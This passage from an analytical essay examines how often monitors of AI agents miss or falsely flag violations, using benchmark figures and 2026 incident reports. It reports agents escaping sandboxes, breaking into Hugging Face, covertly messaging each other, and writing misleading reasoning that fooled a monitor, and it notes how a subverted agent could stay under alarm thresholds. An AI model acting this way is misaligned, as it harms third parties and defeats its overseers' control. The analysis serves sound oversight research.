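That conclusion depends on the attacker behaving as the example assumes. An attacker who knew about the test could keep the agent from setting off alarms in most sessions. With these figures, if a subverted agent sets off alarms in fewer than about 39% of its sessions, the ratio tends to move towards "flawed", and watching for longer makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

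The calculation also assumes that the agent's condition did not change. If an attacker plants instructions in a bug report on Tuesday, Monday's sessions without violations are no evidence about the agent's condition afterwards. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators of deployed models should therefore check whether the system's behaviour has changed, using change-point detection.

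The cumulative sum, a classical method of this kind, works like Wald's test except that the ratio never drops below 1. After nine quiet sessions followed by five alarms, the ordinary ratio would be 243/512, still slightly in favour of a flaw, while the cumulative sum would be 243. However, an agent watched for long enough will cross the threshold by chance, so the operator has to set the threshold according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

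### When one cause sets off many alarms

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation for repeated alarms, because software faults tend to recur. If a configuration file names a package server that the company has shut down, the agent may try that server at the start of every session and be blocked by the wrapper each time. The 20% alarm rate for flawed agents might then mean that a fifth of them set off an alarm in every session and the rest never do.

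In that case, the four alarms after the first add no information. If sound and subverted agents behave the same way, the probabilities stay at 70.6%, 28.5% and 0.9% however many alarms arrive. The analyst who multiplied the ratios would put subversion at 71% instead of the correct 0.9%.

If flaws repeat and attacks vary from session to session, repeated alarms are evidence against an attack. The chance of five alarms is then 20% for a flawed agent and about 8% for a subverted one, so five alarms favour a flaw by about 2.6 to 1. But attacks can also repeat, as when an instruction planted in a bug report reaches every session that reads the report.

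Jung and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test. When attempts are related, the analyst can't multiply the separate ratios and needs the joint probability of the whole sequence instead. They expected failures to come in runs, which would make the test reach a decision threshold sooner. The faster decision would be no more reliable, because later failures add less information than the test's calculation gives them.

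Julisch (2003), in *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms*, studied alarms from intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for signs of attack. He found that a few dozen root causes generally accounted for more than 90% of a system's alarms, and that most of these causes kept producing alarms until someone removed them.

One commercial site's detection system raised 156,380 alarms in April 2001. Julisch grouped alarms that had similar sources, targets, types and times, and the 13 largest groups covered 95% of the log. A search engine on the site's own web servers caused more than 100,000 alarms by writing the dots in web addresses as "%2E", which is legal but was flagged as an attack. Another group of only 861 alarms came from an outside machine that had begun to communicate with the firewall through an unknown protocol, and Julisch's investigation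 suggested that this was a real covert channel.

An analyst can reduce the problem by counting each group of related alarms as one observation, but must first know which alarms are related. Julisch warned that his groups could only suggest a root cause, which someone then had to confirm.

Another approach is to estimate the joint probability directly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents, although its aim is to predict whether a run will end in a wrong answer, not to explain why. After each step, a second model scores the agent's progress. The test divides the probability of the whole sequence of scores in failing runs by its probability in successful runs, so it allows for scores that depend on each other. If the analyst knew those probabilities exactly, flagging a run when this ratio reached 1/α would keep the chance of ever flagging a successful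 run at or below α, however long the run lasted. For α = 1% the threshold is 100, almost the same as Wald's.

Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimated them with a classifier trained on past runs with known outcomes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that using an estimate weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the sample of past runs.

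Using the same method to separate flaws from subversion would take data that few companies are likely to have. To keep the share of flawed agents wrongly accused of being subverted below 1%, with 99% confidence, the formula in *E-valuator* requires at least 459 recorded runs of agents known to be flawed. Learning the ratio would take further runs, including some of agents known to be subverted. A company could stage attacks to get the runs of subverted agents, but real attackers might behave differently.

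### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Security researchers faced the problem of rare attacks long before AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detection system can be. He imagined a site whose few dozen computers produce 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two attempted intrusions a day that each affect ten records. So 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belong to an intrusion.

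| Share of intrusive records flagged | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that point to a real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing nearly a third of the intrusive records lowers the probability that an alarm is real by only eight percentage points. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 makes the alarms almost useless. At that rate, a system that judges records in batches of ten would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

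Axelsson thought that operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. He found that several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high to meet his requirement, though the best came close.

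The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and noted that a fuller treatment would distinguish between kinds of intrusion and would not assume ten records for each. The number of records matters a good deal. An attacker who uses a stolen account for a week leaves traces in far more than ten records, so intrusive records are less rare and an alarm about one of them is more credible.

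Axelsson's calculation also has only two outcomes, intrusion and no intrusion, so an alarm caused by a broken program counts as false. In the example with a million agents, only 0.9% of alarms point to a subverted agent, but 29.4% point to an agent with something wrong with it. The alarms are therefore more useful than Axelsson's measure suggests to a company that wants to find defects as well as attackers. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones.

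A low base rate does not justify ignoring alarms either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for the same problem, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### How base rates differ

Attacks are rarer at some sites than at others. At one of the two laboratories that Jung and colleagues studied, 39% of the outside machines that made contact in a day were known to be bad (74,542 of 190,928). At the other, 0.3% were (91 of 29,528).

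Much of the difference came from where the monitors were. The first laboratory's monitor was outside the firewall and captured traffic that the firewall was about to block. The second laboratory's monitor was inside and captured almost none of that traffic. Without the machines that had tried the blocked ports, the first laboratory would have had 159 known bad machines out of 116,545, or about 0.14%. These are shares of machines, so they can't be compared directly with Axelsson's share of records. But they show that one network can have two very different base rates, depending on which traffic the monitor captures.

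The same applies to agents. Suppose an agent reads bug reports that anyone on the internet can write, and that 1% of such agents are subverted instead of 0.01%, while 1% are flawed, as before. If the alarm probabilities stay the same, then after a single alarm there is a 38% chance that the agent is sound, a 16% chance that it is flawed and a 47% chance that it is subverted. For an agent that reads only the company's own code, where perhaps one in a million is subverted, the same alarm would leave the chance of subversion below 1 in 10,000. A company that uses the same base rate for both agents will therefore misjudge at least one of them.

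Other evidence can make up for a low base rate. Suppose the analyst finds that the agent read an instruction to contact the blocked host just before it tried to, and that this finding is 100 times more likely with a subverted agent than with a sound or flawed one. Added to one alarm, the finding raises the chance of subversion in the original example from 0.9% to 46%. A base rate 100 times higher would have almost the same effect, because both act as multipliers in Bayes' rule. But the finding has to be separate evidence from the alarm, so a second monitor that checked the same address against the same list would add nothing.

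Context can also remove false alarms. Three of the 33 false positives at Jung and colleagues' first laboratory came from machines that were only responding to a connection that someone inside had started, and a record of those connections would have excluded them. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) found that many failed connections had harmless causes, such as a service that had stopped running. Keeping track of which services were available eliminated 29% of the false positives in one dataset and 77% in another.

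Removing false alarms helps much more with finding defects than with finding attackers. If the company in the first example kept its allowlist up to date and cut the alarm rate for sound agents from 0.5% to 0.1%, an agent that set off one alarm would have a 32% chance of being sound, a 66% chance of being flawed and a 2% chance of being subverted. Most alarms would then indicate a real problem, but a subverted agent would still be only three times as likely as a flawed one to set off an alarm.

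## What error rates do monitors show in tests?

In tests from 2026 where researchers knew the correct label of every case, monitors for AI agents had false-negative rates from zero to more than 80% and false-positive rates from zero to nearly 80%. The monitors differ in quality, and the same monitor can do well on one set of cases and badly on another.

### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the best-known early tests of this kind, evaluating intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The laboratory generated artificial network traffic modelled on that of an Air Force base and added attacks at known times. It counted the attacks each detector caught and the false alarms each raised.

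McHugh (2000) objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic. This objection matters most for the false alarm rate, because false alarms come from background traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed traffic from faulty but harmless software, so a detector that raises few false alarms on clean artificial traffic may raise them constantly on a real network.

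### Generic rules on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five general rules to agent runs that other researchers had recorded. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. There is no threshold to choose, and a run counts as flagged if it breaks any rule at any step.

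The largest set of runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The rules missed 577 of 1,931 successful attacks, a false-negative rate of 29.9%. They also flagged 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack, a false-positive rate of 29.3%. Because there were so few runs without an attack, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across 22 models, the false-negative rate varied from 8.3% to 51.6%.

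In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it broke one only at that call. An alarm at the harmful call is early enough for a wrapper to block the call, but too late for a monitor that only reports to prevent it.

The false alarms occurred because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. Every payment therefore broke the payment rule, whoever had asked for it. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks, where agents seldom pay or send anything, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

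The alarms on harmless payments were correct under the rules as written, but they count as false because AgentDojo's labels record only whether an attack succeeded.

A narrower rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account records. On the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the plain payment rule. It also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

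The five rules did worst on R-Judge, a collection of agent records with both safe and unsafe behaviour. They flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, and rules about types of action can't detect it.

### Four monitors on the same runs

*VIGIL* (2026) compares four monitors on agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. The policy was whatever the skill's documentation required, such as validating a file before using it. Agents broke the policy in 72 of the 152 runs.

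- AgentSpec checks its rules against each action as the agent proposes it. It caught 34 of the 72 violating runs and flagged 12 of the 80 permitted ones.
- Progent turns the policy into an allowlist of tool calls. It caught 40 violating runs and flagged 47 permitted ones, because the documentation rarely lists every safe command.
- A language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read each whole log. It caught 48 violating runs and flagged 5 permitted ones.
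- VIGIL, the researchers' own monitor, uses the same language model to translate the documentation into formal rules, and a solver then checks the whole log against them. It caught 69 violating runs and flagged 8 permitted ones.

One of VIGIL's misses resulted from an incomplete log. An agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required an integrity check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the log showed only that the agent had run it. One of the false alarms resulted from an error in translating the documentation into a formal rule. The documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the rule left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

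The researchers also ran the monitors on AgentDojo and on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of safe planning for agents that act in a physical environment. Many violations in these benchmarks are visible in a single action, such as a prohibited command. AgentSpec missed 53% of the violating runs in the skills test but about 3% on AgentDojo. The language-model judge missed 33% in the skills test, 1% on AgentDojo and about 10% on SafeAgentBench.

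Two studies tested monitors on published AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and got different miss rates. The five generic rules missed 29.9% of successful attacks, while none of the four monitors in *VIGIL* missed more than 5% of the violations. The studies selected different runs and gave their monitors different policies, so these figures don't show which monitors are better.

### A simulated robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test of a monitor for an agent that controls a robot arm on a mobile base. The agent requests one of six capabilities, such as grasping an object. Before the robot moves, one check decides whether the capability is allowed in the current setting, and another compares the details of the request with limits on force, speed and location. While the robot is moving, an execution watcher looks for new problems, such as excessive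 force or a person coming too close.

Half of the trials included an unauthorised request, in which the agent lacked a permission, entered a forbidden zone or handled a restricted object. In the other half, the simulator introduced one of six problems during execution, each equally often. Over 1,000 trials, the checks blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 authorised ones.

The full system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, averaged over five repeats. In a separate experiment where they removed one component at a time, Qin and colleagues measured 97.2% for the full system. The two figures are compatible, since results varied by about 2.7 percentage points between repeats.

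When Qin and colleagues removed the execution watcher, interception stayed at 97.2%, but the system detected none of the violations that arose while the robot was moving. This was inevitable because no other component observes the robot after the checks have approved a request. The result confirms that advance checks cannot replace monitoring during execution, but it gives little information about how well the watcher works.

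With the watcher in place, the system detected 61.3% of violations during execution. That figure largely reflects the simulation's inputs, because Qin and colleagues set the watcher's chance of detecting a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting, which averages 0.6. The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases where a person came too close, because the simulation used that signal only in the setting where people share the robot's space.

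Qin and colleagues also tested the monitor at sensitivities from 0 to 1. At the highest sensitivity, it detected 96.4% of violations. They write that a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms, but they did not measure false alarms in this experiment, so the results give no basis for choosing a setting.

The interception figure depends just as heavily on the simulation. Qin and colleagues rebuilt two other published safety systems in their simulator, and both also intercepted 96.2%, because all three systems used the same checks in advance. A simpler set of fixed rules intercepted 59.5%. Qin and colleagues found no false alarms, which they attribute to the clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised requests in their scenarios. They expect some false alarms on real robots.

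The 17 missed requests also show the limits of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. An audit of 240,000 logged decisions found no request that had bypassed the checks, and the unauthorised requests got through because the checks approved them.

### Learned policies and risk limits

*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a monitor that learns an access policy from samples of normal behaviour. It caught all 10 staged violations in an application that answers questions from a knowledge base, and 8 of 10 in an IT support application. The overall false-negative rate was 10%, but with only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%.

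Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their worst-case monitor with limits of 20%, 50% and 80% on the risk of a leak. They compared it with a simpler monitor that applies a cut-off to each probability separately. On 197 runs of shell commands with a limit of 50%, neither monitor raised a false alarm, but the simpler one missed 29.8% of violations while the worst-case monitor missed none.

When Solko-Breslin and colleagues raised the limit to 80%, the simpler monitor missed only 6.1% of violations, though about 3% of its alarms were now false. Raising the limit also changed which runs counted as violations, because the exact worst-case calculation at that limit determined the correct answer. The lower miss rate at 80% therefore does not mean that the monitor would catch more real leaks.

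### The results together

Several of the rates below come from dividing the published counts.

| Test | Monitor | Violating / permitted cases | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | Five generic rules | 1,931 / 123 | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Rule about unknown payees | 576 / 25 | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| R-Judge | Five generic rules | 301 / 270 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
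| Agents with skills | AgentSpec | 72 / 80 | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| Agents with skills | Progent | 72 / 80 | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| Agents with skills | Language-model judge | 72 / 80 | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| Agents with skills | VIGIL | 72 / 80 | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentDojo, second study | Language-model judge | 300 / 329 | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| SafeAgentBench | Language-model judge | 248 / 298 | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Simulated robot | Checks before execution | 507 / 493 | 3.4% | 0% |
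| Shell commands, 50% limit | Separate yes-or-no cut-offs | 197 in total | 29.8% | 0% |
| Shell commands, 50% limit | Worst-case risk | 197 in total | 0% | 0% |

### Precision at one violation in 1,000

Most operators would expect violations to be much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, which would make precision lower there. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaks the policy and each monitor keeps its measured error rates. A million actions would then include 1,000 violations and 999,000 permitted actions.

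For VIGIL, with its rates from the skills test:

- Violations caught: 1,000 × 69/72 ≈ 958
- False alarms: 999,000 × 8/80 = 99,900
- Precision: 958 / (958 + 99,900) ≈ 0.95%

For the five generic rules, with their rates from AgentDojo:

- Violations caught: 1,000 × 1,354/1,931 ≈ 701
- False alarms: 999,000 × 36/123 ≈ 292,390
- Precision: 701 / (701 + 292,390) ≈ 0.24%

In the tests, VIGIL's precision was 89.6%. The generic rules would have had a higher precision, 97.4% (1,354 of 1,390 alarms), but only because the researchers had almost sixteen times as many successful attacks as harmless runs.

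The calculation treats each run as a single action because both studies judged whole runs, and this greatly affects the result. If a run has 50 actions, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the policy, about 4.9% of runs would contain a violation and VIGIL's precision per run would be about 33%. To predict the number of false alarms, an operator therefore needs to know whether a published rate refers to actions or runs.

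If one case in 1,000 is a violation, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower for half of the alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 permitted cases with no false alarms. The skills test had 80 permitted cases. The robot simulation had no false alarms in 493 permitted requests, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.6%, in which case only about 14% of alarms would be correct.

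### Balanced test sets

Researchers often test monitors on roughly equal numbers of violating and permitted cases, because a realistic mix would contain too few violations to measure how many the monitor misses. The share of violations missed and the share of permitted cases wrongly flagged remain meaningful in these tests. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, does not carry over to ordinary use, where violations are rarer.

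The F1 score, a common summary that combines precision with the share of violations caught, has the same problem. In the skills test, VIGIL's F1 was 92.6% and the language-model judge's was 76.8%. At one violation in 1,000, the same error rates give about 1.9% for VIGIL and 2.1% for the judge, which reverses the order. I wouldn't read much into the judge's lead, since it rests on a difference of three false alarms. But the example shows that an operator can't rely on F1 scores from a balanced set to choose a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues report only F1 scores for their comparison of judges with formal monitors, so readers can't tell how many errors were false alarms.

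The share of violations can also change with the agent's instructions. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents that couldn't see the facts they needed to apply the policy broke it in 286 of 300 risky cases. When the researchers added the organisation's general rules to the prompt, the number fell to 122. A monitor with constant error rates would have had lower precision after the change.

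*VIGIL* also tested its monitor on a less selective sample: 216 executions of skills that companies and open-source projects had already published, run with dummy versions of the outside tools. The monitor raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34, a precision of 77% compared with 90% in the main test. Even in this sample, at least 16% of the runs broke a policy.

### Synthetic violations

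Researchers who add violations to a test also determine how easy those violations are to find. The shell-command runs that Solko-Breslin and colleagues used contained no data leaks, so they ended every run with an added step in which the agent shared its final output. A real leak might happen halfway through a run, or in several small parts. The researchers also left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules in total, because calculating the exact answer would have taken too much computation. This excluded the longest and most complicated runs, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.

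In the robot simulation, the six problems during execution were equally common, but real faults are unlikely to be so evenly distributed. If most real incidents involved people coming too close, the watcher's overall detection rate would be closer to 25% than to 61%.

Recorded attacks are more realistic than randomly generated ones, but they are fixed, and a monitor that catches them may still miss attacks by an adversary who adapts to it. Some sets of recordings also contain no permitted behaviour, so they can't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests its five rules on one such set, STAC, which contains 483 attacks made up of steps that look harmless individually. The rules caught 71.8% of the attacks.

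### Labels written by the policy's authors

The labels depend on the labellers' judgement, and in several of these tests the same people built the monitor, interpreted the policy and labelled the cases. For part of the skills test, the researchers had a language model pick out runs in which the documentation stated an enforceable policy and the agent's actions seemed relevant to it, then labelled those runs by hand. Selecting runs this way is a sensible way to find usable cases, but it probably removes many of the vague policies and borderline actions that operators have to deal with.

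The problem is greater when the correct answers come from the monitor's logic, as in the tests by Alamdari and colleagues and by Solko-Breslin and colleagues. If the formal rule misrepresents what the policy's writers wanted, the monitor and the answer key will share the mistake, and it will count as a success.

Labels from other researchers avoid this, but they may not match the policy, as happened with the AgentDojo payments. Independent labels also don't stop researchers from changing a monitor after seeing how it performs. The researchers who tested the five generic rules found two mistakes in how their program matched tool names, one of which treated the letters "ack" in unrelated names as an approval. Fixing them raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. Both corrections look justified, and the researchers published the earlier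 figures, but fresh runs would have tested the corrected program better.

Researchers sometimes question the labels instead. Half of the permitted cases that AgentGuardian rejected had inputs up to five times longer than expected or took up to ten times as long to process. *AgentGuardian* counts these as false rejections but suggests that they could be genuine anomalies. An operator worried about runaway costs might agree, but a user with an unusually long document would probably call the rejection a mistake.

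## How often are monitors wrong in real use?

In the clearest published example from real use, 92% of the sessions that a monitor flagged turned out to be authorised work. Little is known about how many violations monitors miss. A company can measure what share of its monitor's alarms are false by reviewing the flagged sessions, but to count the misses it would have to search the far more numerous sessions that weren't flagged. Most of the figures also come from companies evaluating monitors they built.

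### Snowflake's flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, published a review in October 2026 of how its staff's AI agents had behaved. The company's detector processes a whole session in order, including the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, and checks mainly for people using agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 of the sessions it had flagged.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
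|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%. If all 28 unresolved cases proved real, it would be 8.0% (49 of 610).

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that an agent's technique and the detector's confidence were no substitute for context. Reviewers had to find out who had requested the work, whether that person was allowed to request it, and what the agent's actions had led to.

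Snowflake warns against treating these results as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, and the reviewers applied conservative criteria, which would tend to keep the confirmed count low. The review gives no false-positive rate because that depends on how many permitted sessions the detector passed. The rate would be about 5.6% if the 610 sessions came from a total of 10,000, but about 0.06% if they came from a million.

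Snowflake is developing the detector as a feature of its Cortex AI Gateway product, so it had a commercial reason to make the detector look good. That makes the low precision easier to believe. I would give less weight to the 98.2% accuracy that Snowflake mentions for fast models in its plans. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 98.2% accurate if 1.8% of sessions broke the policy.

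Another version of the post, apparently later, omits the 610-session review without correcting it. Snowflake describes there a small model that screens each trajectory (the recorded sequence of an agent's steps) and a more capable model that reassesses the flagged ones using extra context, such as the user's role. In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network mapping.

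One correct alarm in three is much better than 3.4%, but it counts people instead of sessions, and with only three cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Snowflake says the system now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. About one of those 36 flags would be correct if precision were 3.4%, compared with 12 if it were one in three.

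Snowflake also ran the system on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by staging attacks. It initially found risky activity by every tester, but issued no alerts after accounting for what the testers were authorised to do. Relying on authorisation is a weakness, however, because an adversary who took over a tester's agent could do a good deal of harm within the tester's authorised scope.

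### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI published much larger numbers in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did, along with the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour.

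Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 raised a moderate alert, but that isn't the rate of violations. There were no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent did anything that serious or that the monitor missed every case.

OpenAI did have some evidence about misses. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. This is a fair test because the employees' reports didn't come from the monitor, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If the monitor caught 10 out of 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence. If it caught 100 out of 100, that figure would fall to about 3%.

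Those limits apply only to the kinds of violations that employees notice. Employees are most likely to report an agent that deletes their files or interrupts their work, and less likely to notice one that finishes its task by forbidden means. Also, nobody had designed the reported cases to evade the monitor.

The figures also covered only internal coding work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored. That figure could be correct, but it doesn't measure monitoring gaps in other kinds of work.

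OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a larger system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs of its frontier models, as well as internal use of its coding agent.

### Violations found weeks or months later

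When a company discovers an old violation, it also learns that its monitoring missed that violation at the time. Two companies have published enough dates from 2026 to work out how long some violations went undetected.

| Event | When it happened | When the company recognised it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents began leaving messages for each other | May 12 | July 19 to 20 | About 10 weeks |
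| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Earliest of three intrusions by Anthropic's models | April | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| A further intrusion by an Anthropic model | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

The ten-week interval needs explaining because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports earlier signs. Agents were using a package server as a message board, and in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent doing this, as well as forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy use by agents made the server fail, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team blocked a route to higher privileges and later rebuilt the server, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Agents had built a new one by July 8.

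OpenAI's staff had noticed symptoms twice before the July 19 alert that led to the full investigation. Monitoring failed partly because people did not pass on and connect what they had already seen, which a better detector would not necessarily have fixed.

An outside party can also detect an effect without knowing its source. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automated security removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic did not learn that its model was responsible until its review in July.

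Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions that monitors miss. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. But the Anthropic intrusions found in July affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Companies may also take time to publish what they know. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 16, came with six reports of behaviour observed over the previous six months. The delay before publication was therefore at most about six months, but the exact delay for each report isn't given.

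These intervals can't provide a false-negative rate, because they include only violations that somebody eventually found. They probably also understate how long violations tend to go unnoticed, since the table omits those nobody has found yet.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation and count as one incident.

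The rate does not apply to ordinary use. In these cybersecurity exercises, the models had instructions to break into a system and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. A configuration mistake also gave them internet access, contrary to their prompts.

A later assessment by Anthropic corrected the count. The original search for relevant runs had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts (the full records of runs) from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Even a perfect reviewer of the original 141,006 runs would have missed this incident, because the search had not included those transcripts.

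Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring about intrusions over the internet, but the initial scan would tend to miss a violation that stayed inside Anthropic's systems. The count also leaves out an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported that incident on August 4.

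Anthropic had an interest in finding few incidents, although it published a correction that made its record look worse. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Existing monitors tested on the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents from its first review. The percentages below are the share of each model's turns or actions that the monitor would have flagged or blocked.

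| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, which checks an action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads the record afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The cyber classifiers appear to perform best, and a single flagged turn would have ended the session. But they also reacted to the instructions alone, because this kind of exercise asks the model to attack something. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much permitted work, so an alarm there would provide very little information.

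The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's chain of thought as true. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written there that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The internal research model eventually wrote that it had attacked a real system, and the monitor probably would have missed the incident without that statement. Running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it would avoid both problems, but it would take more computation and probably produce more false alarms.

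Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. OpenAI ran a similar test by replaying the July incident through its expanded system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

Both companies already knew what had happened when they ran these tests, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI had used the findings of its investigation to make one of its monitors better at catching the same kinds of behaviour. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

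An escape in September is better evidence, since the monitors had to catch it as it happened. A model in training reached the internet through a fault in the system that looks up domain names. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, this is a single success, and OpenAI could not have reported an escape it had failed to notice.

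### Estimating what two monitors both missed

A company that runs two monitors on the same work can estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 violations found by monitor A and 30 found by monitor B, with 20 found by both.

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Missed by A | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

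Monitor A found 20 of B's 30 violations, or two-thirds. If A also finds two-thirds of all violations, then its 40 are two-thirds of a total of 60. In general:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

Here that gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 violations in total. The monitors found 50 different violations between them, so both missed an estimated 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many in a later catch have marks. With counts this small, a 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 50 to 70, so both monitors might have missed between 0 and about 20 violations.

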